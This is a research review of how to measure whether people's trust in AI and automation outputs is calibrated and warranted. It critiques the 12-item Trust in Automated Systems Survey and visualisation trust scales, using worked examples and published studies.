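# Perceived and warranted trust in AI outputs: can trust scales from visualisation research measure calibrated reliance?

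## What it means for trust in an AI system to be warranted

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when they cannot be sure that it will. Researchers first studied it in people who worked with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and plant controllers. They now also study it, often using a questionnaire, in people who take advice from machine-learning systems about loans, skin lesions or charts. A person can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A questionnaire score measures how much trust the person reports, but not how much the system deserves or what the person will do with its next piece of advice.

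Suppose that two loan officers, Ruth and Daniel, get recommendations from the same AI system on the same 100 applications, and the system is right on 80 of them. Afterwards, both officers rate the statement "I can trust the system" 6 out of 7, and both guess that it is right about four times in five. But Ruth accepted all 100 recommendations, while Daniel accepted 77 of the 80 right ones and rejected 17 of the 20 wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as getting the case right, Ruth handled 80 applications correctly and Daniel 94, despite their identical ratings.

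### Attitude and behaviour

Definitions of trust in automation usually start from Lee and See's (2004) research review, *Trust in Automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Others had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being at risk. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that changes what people do. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, and reliance, meaning what the user does with the system or its advice, is the behaviour at the end.

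An AI system's trustworthiness depends on how well it does what the user needs, whatever the user believes about it. The same system can therefore be trustworthy for one user and not for another. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, give the example of a diagnostic system that is right 85 per cent of the time. A novice who would do worse alone can reasonably call it trustworthy, while an expert might require 95 per cent. The paper also describes two patients who both want a melanoma classifier to reach 90 per cent. The classifier reaches 95 per cent on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, so it is trustworthy for the patient with light skin but not for the patient with dark skin.

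Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation that does not merit it, and disuse when people reject automation that would have helped. In one of their examples of misuse, pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators refused to use automated controllers. Research on AI advice defines the corresponding terms more narrowly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, Ruth over-relied 20 times and never under-relied, while Daniel did each three times. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct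 advice and rejecting incorrect advice, though researchers have not agreed on one way to score it.

People tend to rely on automation they trust, but trust only loosely predicts reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a loan officer whose bank has abolished manual scoring will use the AI whatever they think of it. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See also report a result in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were then more likely to disuse the automated ones.

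Schlicker and colleagues explain some of this with two thresholds. A person trusts a system once they have seen enough signs of trustworthiness to pass their personal trust threshold, which is lower for naturally trusting people. Whether they act on that trust depends on a second threshold, which rises with the stakes. Someone may trust a diagnostic system and still ask for a second opinion when the diagnosis is cancer.

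### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe good trust. These are easier to follow with a simple numerical example, in which each user expresses trust as the percentage of outputs they expect to be right.

Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side; above the line lies overtrust and below it distrust. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, turns the picture into a subtraction:

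Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the human's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. Trust counts as well calibrated if the gap, H − M, is no larger than a chosen threshold τ in either direction. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and the threshold is 10 points, a user who expects it to be right 85 per cent of the time has a gap of +5 and is well calibrated. A user who expects 95 per cent has a gap of +15 and over-trusts, while one who expects 60 per cent has a gap of −20 and under-trusts. The designer can set a lower threshold where mistakes have serious consequences.

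The subtraction only makes sense if trust and trustworthiness share a unit, and a person who circles 6 out of 7 on a trust scale is not predicting 86 per cent accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear how a degree of trust could correspond to a system characteristic such as accuracy at all. The percentages used here assume a shared unit, but a researcher with agreement ratings has to find a way to relate them to trustworthiness.

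Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose a system is right on 50 per cent of business loans, 70 per cent of car loans and 90 per cent of mortgages. One user's trust for the three is 50, 70 and 90, while another's is 68, 70 and 72. Both average 70, which is also the system's average if the three kinds of loan are equally common, so both users would count as calibrated on a measure of average calibration. But the second user's trust rises by only 4 points from business loans to mortgages, while the system's accuracy rises by 40.

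Trust is specific when it matches how reliable each part of a system is, or how reliable the system is at a given time. Lee and See call these functional and temporal specificity. Suppose the loan system reads figures off payslips with 95 per cent accuracy and predicts defaults with 55 per cent. A user with a single trust level of 75 for the whole system trusts the reading 20 points too little and the prediction 20 points too much, and the two errors cancel in the average. Now suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time for eleven months and 60 per cent in the twelfth, after a jump in interest rates. A user who trusts it at the yearly average of 87.5 is only 2.5 points too low for the first eleven months, but 27.5 points too high in the twelfth, when errors are most frequent.

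Some evidence suggests that people can manage functional specificity. In plant-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Han and Schulz's *Beyond Trust Building* applies a similar idea to visual analytics, software that combines computation with interactive charts. It treats trust in the data, the computation, the visualisation and the interaction separately, because a faithful chart can display badly collected data.

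Daniel told right outputs from wrong ones, one application at a time. This report calls that ability discrimination. None of the properties above quite captures it, though it resembles temporal specificity applied to a single output. Ruth's trust was well calibrated for the system as a whole, but she had no discrimination.

A user's ability to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than the system's average performance. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi et al. (2020) describe a two-way classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals to the user. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, and that the two groups are equal in size. A user who knows this can follow its answers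 for salaried applicants, reverse them for self-employed ones, and be right 90 per cent of the time. Jacovi et al. conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the patterns separating its right answers from its wrong ones are available to the user.

### When trustworthiness is the cause

A person's trust can match a system's capability without being caused by it. Jacovi and Miller's main contribution is a condition that rules this out. They use the term "contract" for what the user trusts the model to do, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. The test is to change the model's ability to keep the contract, or imagine changing it, and see whether the person's trust would change too. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted.

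Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a project with a large budget can pay for both. But the interface does not improve the predictions, and this user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly made it worse. They also cite a real case from other researchers, in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

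A trustworthy model can therefore attract unwarranted trust. A user with unwarranted trust may come to no harm if their level of trust happens to suit the system, but this is luck, and it may not last if the system's accuracy changes. The table shows four hypothetical users of a system whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, with trust again expressed as the percentage of outputs they expect to be right.

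| What the user's trust rests on | Trust at 80% accuracy | Trust at 60% accuracy | Calibration | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's record, read correctly | 80 | 60 | Good both times | Yes |
| A polished interface | 80 | 80 | Good at first, then 20 points too high | No |
| The system's record, read too generously | 95 | 75 | 15 points too high both times | Yes |
| A famous brand | 95 | 95 | 15, then 35 points too high | No |

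Before the drop, no single rating could distinguish the user who had studied the record from the user who liked the interface. The generous reader has the reverse mismatch, because their trust responds to the system but is still too high. Calibration and warrant are therefore different properties, although the literature often treats them as the same. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) equates warranted trust with trust calibrated to trustworthiness, and Jacovi and Miller note that some authors use "calibrated" for what Jacovi and Miller call "warranted".

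They propose turning the definition into an experiment by measuring trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring trust again. The amount that trust changes indicates the level of warranted trust. This is a good test of whether trust responds to the system but a poor test of whether it responds by the right amount, because a user who panicked and dropped from 80 to 20 would score higher than one who moved correctly from 80 to 60. The user also needs time to notice the change. Lee and See report that a fault lowers trust gradually, so an experimenter who measures too early will mistake a user who is slow to adjust for one whose trust is based on the interface.

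That last problem is one reason Schlicker and colleagues separate an accurate assessment of a system from a justified one. A user may weigh all the available evidence properly and still be wrong, because nothing in it indicated that the system would fail in that situation. The error then comes from missing evidence, so the user shouldn't be blamed for poor calibration.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Calibration presupposes that somebody knows which outputs are correct and that the standard of correctness does not change. Both conditions hold for the length of a path, but they often fail for the decisions on which people now consult AI, where goals are vague and the advice may itself change what the user wants. The objection limits where researchers can measure calibration, but the concept still applies to problems with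 a checkable answer, such as whether a lesion is malignant. Most experiments on appropriate reliance need such an answer.

### How researchers judge a questionnaire

A trust scale is a set of items, such as "I can trust the system", whose ratings researchers combine into one or more scores. Researchers should check that the scale works before they use the scores. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes the conventional order of checks for health and social research: experts and respondents review the items, then researchers run a factor analysis, test reliability and test validity.

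Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups items which people answer alike. If people who agree that a chart is clear also agree that it is easy to read, but their answers about honesty are unrelated, the analysis puts clarity and honesty on separate factors. A factor that researchers can interpret becomes a dimension of the scale. Each item has a loading, which is roughly its correlation with the factor, and researchers drop items with weak loadings. *Development and Validation of a Malaysian Blood Donor's Satisfaction Questionnaire* kept items with loadings of 0.40 or more.

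Internal consistency is the extent to which the items of a scale go up and down together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the total score has a variance of 10 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. In the blood donor study, any alpha above 0.7 counts as acceptable. Four rewordings of one question are enough to produce a high alpha. Researchers may also give the scale to the same people twice and correlate the scores. Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, which measures how far people trust others in general, had an internal consistency of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.56 between two sittings seven months apart.

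All these figures come from respondents' answers alone, so a team could compute them for an AI trust scale without knowing whether the AI was ever right.

Construct validity is the evidence that a scale measures the concept it is named for. Factor analysis provides some of this evidence if the factors match the theory. Scores should also correlate with scores on similar scales (convergent validity), should not correlate too closely with measures of something else (discriminant validity), and should differ between groups known to differ in the concept. In Jacovi and Miller's account, trust requires risk, so a researcher who asks people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake has not measured trust, however consistent the answers.

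Criterion validity is evidence that a score predicts an outcome it ought to predict, and even a reliable scale can do badly on it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others, although one would expect complacent people to miss more. A designer who had used the scale to identify careless operators would have picked the wrong people. The result comes from one condition of one experiment, and Lee and See call it unexpected.

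The validity of a trust scale depends as much on which outcome it predicts as on how well it predicts that outcome. A trust score might predict how often people accept an AI's advice but not whether they accept the right advice. A researcher interested in uptake could call that scale valid, but frequency of acceptance is the wrong criterion for calibrated reliance.

### From trustworthiness to outcome

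These distinctions fit into a chain:

trustworthiness → cues → perceived trust → reliance → outcome

Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. According to Schlicker and colleagues, these include accuracy figures in a manual, an explanation of an output, the look of the interface, a company logo or a colleague's opinion. The inference succeeds only if a relevant cue exists and is available, and the user detects it and gives it the right weight. In Schlicker and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob hold the same standards but judge the same system from different cues. Bob relies on a colleague's opinion that, in this case, is unrelated to the system's accuracy. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), Liao and Sundar warn designers about prominent cues like this, which shape people's judgement without reflecting anything about the model. Trust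 based on such cues is unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

Perceived trust is what the user reports, usually on a questionnaire. Schlicker and colleagues would divide it into perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgement about the system, and trust proper, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to it. This distinction is sound in theory but hard to find in people's answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 outputs each from an AI that classifies skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had great difficulty telling the three apart.

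Whether people rely on a system depends on the stakes, the time available, their self-confidence and the lack of alternatives, as well as on their perceived trust. The outcome of that reliance also depends on circumstances other than the advice. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take in a gathering storm. The tool correctly recommends the left path because it is shorter, and the hiker follows the advice, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's reliance was appropriate by the definition above because the advice was correct, even though the outcome was bad.

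Reliance also affects trust, because relying on a system is often the only way to see how it performs. In one experiment, operators' trust did not fully recover when faulty automation improved again. Lee and See suggest that this was partly because operators could no longer watch the automatic controller once they had switched to manual control.

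## What questionnaires from automation research measure

Researchers often measure trust in an AI system with a questionnaire from research on automation. By far the most common is a 12-item scale known by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. It first appeared in a report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and then in a journal in 2000. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) reports that 179 papers had used the scale by 2019, 100 of them in its original form.

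### Twelve statements from thirty words

Earlier questionnaires took their items from theories of trust. Jian's team wanted items that reflected how people understand the word "trust", so they ran three small studies. In the first, seven graduate students of English or linguistics described trust and distrust in writing and judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The team added words from the students' descriptions and dropped unrelated or ambiguous ones, which left 96. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust, and the team kept 15 words for trust and 15 for distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of those words. Some were thinking of trust in automated systems, others of trust between people or trust in general.

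The team first tried a factor analysis of the ratings from the second study, but the factors were hard to interpret because two words can be equally close to trust without being close to each other. They then used cluster analysis to group words that people judged similar, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 clusters.

| Item | Statement | Words in the cluster | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | lie, deception, cheat and four others | Distrust |
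| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky | Distrust |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | suspicion, distrust, mistrust | Distrust |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware | Distrust |
| 5 | The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel | Distrust |
| 6 | I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance | Trust |
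| 7 | The system provides security | security | Trust |
| 8 | The system has integrity | integrity, honour | Trust |
| 9 | The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity | Trust |
| 10 | The system is reliable | reliability, trustworthy, honesty, promise, love, friendship | Trust |
| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust | Trust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity | Trust |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust items by subtracting each rating from 8, then average all 12:

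overall score = [(8 − x₁) + … + (8 − x₅) + x₆ + … + x₁₂] / 12

Someone who gives every distrust item a 2 and every trust item a 5 therefore scores (30 + 35)/12, or about 5.4.

The step from clusters of words to statements is the weakest part of this work. For instance, it is odd that "love" and "friendship" became "The system is reliable". Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, object that the participants rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. Jian's team did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

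Nobody in the three studies rated a particular automated system, either. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed validating the scale by making a system gradually worse, recording how much people use it, and checking whether use and ratings fall together.

### Distrust first

The Trust in Automated Systems Survey always presents its five distrust items before its seven trust items. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original version skews towards positive ratings. *Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2019 comparison the original order produced significantly higher ratings than either a random order or a flipped order that began with the trust items. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* reports the opposite, that scores were higher when positive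 items came first, but that is hard to reconcile with a positive skew in the original scale.

If two groups answer the items in the same order, the bias should raise both averages and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. The bias is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know whether trust is too high. Suppose the fixed order adds 0.4 points to everyone's score, and the researcher has somehow established that 5 is the right level of trust for a system. A user who would have scored 4.8 with a random order now scores 5.2, and so appears to trust the system slightly too much instead of slightly too little, even though their attitude hasn't changed.

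Some samples do not look skewed. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, 297 people completed the scale after using an aid for judging weather hazards in flight, and their scores were roughly normally distributed. This is only weak evidence that the scale is unbiased, because a bias that raised everyone's score equally would not change the shape of the distribution.

Randomising the order is an easy remedy. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) does this with a newer eight-item trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues. It also rewords three positive items as negative ones, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

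Rewording a scale has risks, though. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a scale's validation by altering its components. Rewording is sometimes hard to avoid. In pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, some participants thought "the system" meant the stage setup in a video, so the researchers wrote "arm" instead.

### Trust and distrust as two factors

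Averaging all 12 items makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian's team concluded that it was, because words' average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95. But that correlation shows only that the more a word such as "loyalty" suggests trust, the less it suggests distrust. A person might still trust a system in some respects and distrust it in others.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the assumption on people's ratings of AI. They recruited 1,485 US residents online and showed each one a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian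 as it approached a crosswalk. After each video, participants completed the 12-item scale, with "AI" in place of "system", and rated how risky the scenario was.

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot, false answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car, no failures | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car, failure at the crosswalk | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

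Both scores changed greatly in the expected direction. However, these were easy contrasts, and the highest trust score came from the video in which people saw almost no risk. If trust is defined as an attitude under uncertainty, it is debatable whether a viewer needs to trust a chatbot that says a mouse is smaller than an elephant.

The team then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the correlations between items. Separate factors for trust and distrust fit clearly better than a single factor. The comparative fit index rose from 0.887 to 0.952, just above the 0.95 that counts as good. A second index, which measures error, fell from 0.157 to 0.103 but remained above its target of less than 0.06.

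People's trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. This probably overstates how closely they are related, because it pools people who had seen a good system with people who had seen a bad one. The averages and standard deviations of the four groups imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Trust and distrust were also associated with different emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust.

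All the distrust items describe something bad and all the trust items something good, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could split the items into two factors. They still recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, partly because theorists of trust between people had already argued that the two are distinct.

An example shows what an overall score can conceal. Maya started work at a bank this morning and has no real opinion of its loan system. She gives low ratings to nearly everything, with averages of 2 on the trust items and 1.2 on the distrust items. Tom has used the system for a year. He trusts it to read payslips but has seen it make bad predictions about defaults, so his averages are 5 for trust and 5.4 for distrust. Their overall scores are:

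Maya: (5 × 6.8 + 7 × 2) / 12 = 4

Tom: (5 × 2.6 + 7 × 5) / 12 = 4

Both score exactly at the midpoint, although one knows nothing about the system and the other has strong views. Separate scores would distinguish them, but would not show whether Tom trusts the right parts, because a colleague who trusted the default predictions and distrusted the payslip readings could give the same 12 ratings.

### Current AI applications and a three-item version

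McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale with short written scenarios about current kinds of AI. In the first study, 270 people in the US each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. The AI performed well in half the scenarios and badly in the other half. In the bad version of the phone-plan scenario, the assistant's top recommendation had poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck in the contract for six months.

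A second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead and replaced the medical app with an airline booking app. The dishonest phone assistant put companies that had paid for placement at the top of its list without telling the customer.

Across the two studies, average trust was between 1.6 and 2.3 points higher for the good version of each application than for the bad one, which is a large effect. The differences were much smaller in the weather-hazard experiment, where people worked with the aid. Scores there averaged 4.02 with baseline support, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. The gap may have several causes, because the experiments changed different things. One may be that people who read a vignette learn from the text that a system failed, while people who use a system have to notice the failure themselves.

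McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but averaged all 12 items, which Scharowski's team strongly advises against. They justified the averaging by citing the scale's high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.94), but a high alpha does not establish that the items measure a single dimension. If items correlated at 0.6 within each factor and 0.4 between the factors, alpha for the 12 items would still be 0.92.

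Twelve items are also too many for a researcher tracking how trust changes during a task. McGrath's team therefore looked for the items that correlated best with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to use the system. They kept items 6, 10 and 11, on confidence, reliability and trust, and replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant". Familiarity was among the weakest candidates, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. The short version contains no distrust items, so it cannot distinguish Maya's lack of an opinion from distrust.

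In two further studies, 182 and 180 people read the phone-plan vignettes and completed either the long or the short scale. When performance varied, the average score rose from 3.45 for the bad assistant to 5.05 for the good one on the long scale, and from 2.66 to 5.22 on the short scale. When integrity varied, the short scale again produced the larger difference, although none of its three items mentions integrity.

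Both versions predicted intention well. The team measured intention with three items, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the first two studies, age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust and the version of the vignette together explained 32 to 64 per cent of the variation in intention. Adding the 12-item trust score raised this to 70 to 88 per cent.

Some of that success comes from the method, because participants answered the trust and intention items in one sitting, about the same story and on similar seven-point scales. Someone who had just agreed that they could trust an assistant would be unlikely to then deny that they would follow its recommendation. The short scale also had an advantage because its developers chose the items partly for their correlation with intention.

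### Sensitive to the system, silent about the user

These experiments give good evidence that the scale is sensitive to trustworthiness, at least when the difference is large and obvious. If a system improves and users notice, their average score should rise, so a design team can use the scale to check whether users noticed an improvement. The experiments also resemble the before-and-after test of warranted trust that Jacovi and Miller proposed. However, no participant rated both the good and the bad version of the same system, so the results describe groups and don't show how much any one person's trust would change.

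An individual's score is much harder to interpret. In McGrath's first study, the self-driving car's average score was 4.55 among people who read that it performed well and 2.95 among those who read that it performed badly. The midpoint between these averages is 3.75. If scores were roughly normally distributed, about 25 per cent of the first group scored below 3.75 and about 16 per cent of the second group scored above it, so a score of 3.75 could easily have come from either group.

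Part of the spread in trust scores comes from differences between respondents. Among people who all read the same story about the good car, trust correlated at 0.67 with a general tendency to trust machines, which corresponds to about 45 per cent of the variation in their scores.

There is also no correct score to compare an individual's score with. The same difference between two phone assistants produced a gap of 1.6 points on the long scale and 2.6 on the short one, so a point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of accuracy. A higher score is not always better. Hoffman's scale includes an item on whether users can count on the system "to be correct all the time". A well-informed user of a system that is right 80 per cent of the time should disagree with that item, which would lower their score.

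Intended reliance can differ from observed reliance. McGrath's team point out that social influences or the difficulty of acting can stop people from doing what they intend, and they call for studies of actual behaviour. Verí (2026) reviews measures of competent AI use in *Beyond AI Literacy* and accepts that both versions of the scale predict the intention to rely on AI, but notes that neither gives direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

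Recording behaviour would close only part of this gap, because the intention items do not distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones. Ruth, the loan officer who accepted all 100 of her system's recommendations, could have agreed with "I would follow the system's recommendation". Her answer would have predicted every acceptance, but it would not have shown that 20 of the recommendations were wrong.

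## How visualisation researchers divide trust into dimensions

Researchers who study charts and maps have often measured trust with a single question that asks participants how much they trust a visualisation, on a numeric scale such as 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Several teams have since replaced this question with sets of statements about separate aspects of trust, such as whether a chart is clear and whether its data are believable. They developed these scales on ordinary charts, not AI outputs, but researchers could use the same statements for a chart of an AI's predictions.

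### Problems with a single question

With a single question, people must decide for themselves what trust means. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* points out that researchers usually give participants no clear definition, so one person may rate the honesty of the data and another the quality of the design. Two people with the same attitude may also choose different numbers, and results on scales of different lengths are hard to compare. Researchers had rarely checked whether such ratings were reliable or valid. The paper describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which people chose a map for a firetruck in an imagined emergency and also rated the maps. People did not always choose the maps with high trust ratings.

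The paper's ideal is "calibrated trust", which readers reach by evaluating a chart critically instead of accepting or dismissing it outright. This is looser than Lee and See's definition, in which trust has to match a system's capabilities. A reader can think hard about a misleading chart and still believe it. A trust rating doesn't measure how hard the reader thought or whether the chart deserved their trust.

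*Trust in Information Visualization* (Mayr, Hynek and colleagues, 2019) calls for measures that cover several aspects of trust. It also separates trust perception, the user's evaluation of a chart, from trustworthiness, the properties of the chart and its data that lead users to trust it. Under this definition, if readers trust colourful charts, then colour makes a chart more trustworthy, even if someone invented the figures. Jacovi and Miller would call the resulting trust unwarranted. Mayr and colleagues include accuracy and completeness among the properties that matter, and they warn about misplaced trust, but their definition still mixes properties that lead users to trust a chart with properties that justify that trust.

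### Five statements about a chart

In *Do You Trust What You See?*, Pandey, McKinley and colleagues (2023) proposed five dimensions of trust, based on overlaps between earlier accounts in fields such as sociology, management and robotics. Participants rate one statement for each dimension on a five-point scale.

| Dimension | What it covers | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Knowing the data, the topic and the visualisation | "I am familiar with the topic or data this visualization presents." |
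| Clarity | How easy the chart is to understand | "I understand what this visualization is trying to tell me." |
| Credibility | Whether the chart is accurate and shows real data | "I believe the visualization shows real data." |
| Reliability | Whether the chart will support sound decisions | "I would rely on the facts in this visualization." |
| Confidence | Feeling confident about interpreting the chart | "I would feel confident using the information to make a decision." |

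The last two statements closely resemble questions that Mayr and colleagues had suggested for measuring what users intend to do, but here they serve as dimensions of trust. This makes the name "reliability" slightly misleading, because people who agree with the statement are describing their willingness to rely on the chart, not how often such charts have been right.

*What does it mean to trust a visualization?*, a blog post from the same group at Washington University in St. Louis, explains some of the reasoning. It starts from three bases of trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability becomes clarity, because the main purpose of a chart is to communicate. Benevolence becomes credibility, the expectation that the chart's maker has not misled readers through malice or incompetence. Integrity becomes reliability. Replacing ability with clarity changes the meaning a good deal. A diagnostic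 system has ability if its diagnoses are right, whereas a chart has ability in this sense if people can read it, even if its figures are invented.

Researchers also cannot calculate the internal consistency of a dimension's score, such as credibility, because each dimension has only one statement and Cronbach's alpha needs at least two items. The five dimensions came from the literature, not from a factor analysis, so it was unclear whether people's answers would fall into five groups.

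Pandey's team tested the statements in two experiments. They said they were studying users' perceptions and behaviour, not the "objective" trustworthiness of the data or charts. In the first experiment, 500 people in the US each rated 30 charts, drawn at random from 410 that included news graphics, scientific figures, government charts and infographics. The participants also took a 12-question test of visualisation literacy, the ability to read charts correctly.

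News charts received significantly higher ratings for credibility, reliability and confidence than charts from any other source. Scientific charts received the lowest ratings on every dimension except familiarity, where the sources did not differ significantly. Pandey and colleagues suggest that news designers make more engaging charts, while scientific and government charts are often technical and full of data.

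If the news charts in the collection were more accurate than the others, readers may have noticed signs of quality and trusted them for good reason, but if they were less accurate, readers trusted the wrong charts. The experiment recorded whether people believed a chart showed real data, but not whether the data was real.

Black-and-white charts scored lower than colourful ones for clarity, reliability and confidence, although colour does not make figures more dependable. However, the team compared different published charts, not versions of the same chart with and without colour. Colour may therefore not be the cause, as the black-and-white charts may also have been older, denser or more often scientific.

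### Which dimensions matched people's rankings

The second experiment tested whether the five ratings were closely related to what people call trust. For each dimension, Pandey and colleagues took the three charts with the highest average ratings and the three with the lowest, leaving out charts with few ratings or a lot of disagreement. Fifteen new participants, all with bachelor's degrees, ranked each set of six by how much they trusted the charts and explained their rankings. The instructions did not mention the dimensions.

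| Dimension | How the ratings matched the trust rankings |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | All three high-rated charts trusted, all three low-rated charts distrusted |
| Clarity | All three high-rated charts trusted, all three low-rated charts distrusted |
| Credibility | Two of three on each side |
| Confidence | Two of three on each side |
| Reliability | No obvious separation |

The results for credibility and confidence are weaker than they look. There are 20 ways to pick three charts out of six, so if "trusted" means the top three in the average ranking, a dimension unrelated to trust would match all three one time in 20 and at least two half the time. Only familiarity and clarity did clearly better than chance.

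The failure of the reliability ratings matters because "I would rely on the facts in this visualization" is one of the two statements closest to actual reliance. Pandey's team suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, or that people understand reliability in different ways. Six charts and 15 people are too few to conclude that willingness to rely is unrelated to trust, but the experiment does not support using the reliability rating as a stand-in for trust, let alone for appropriate reliance.

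When participants explained their rankings, 12 of the 15 mentioned the chart's source, 10 mentioned their familiarity with the topic, and only three mentioned accuracy. The rest may still have cared about accuracy, because people who cannot check a chart's figures have to judge them by something else, and a good source is a reasonable sign of accuracy.

### Differences between readers

A larger follow-up found a different order of reasons. McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Trustworthy by Design*, asked 40 people in the US to rank five sets of six charts and explain each ranking, then analysed the answers of 37. Clarity came first, mentioned by 31 people. Chart type came second, mentioned by 18, and the source was only third.

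Each participant tended to reuse the same reasons. On average, participants gave 4.6 different reasons across the five rounds, and 20 of the 37 repeated at least one reason in four or more rounds. But participants disagreed, sometimes about the same chart. One found an infographic about a basketball lockout "meandering and cluttered", while another called it "fun to look at and easy to follow". A third participant ranked it first because so much information seemed to support it.

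Two people can therefore give a chart the same trust rating after judging different things. One participant looked for named sources and distrusted an unfamiliar website. Another never mentioned sources but suspected that the makers of infographics were trying to hide the data. With a scale of fixed statements, both would rate the same aspects, but each aspect would carry the same weight for everyone, even though these two participants weighed them differently.

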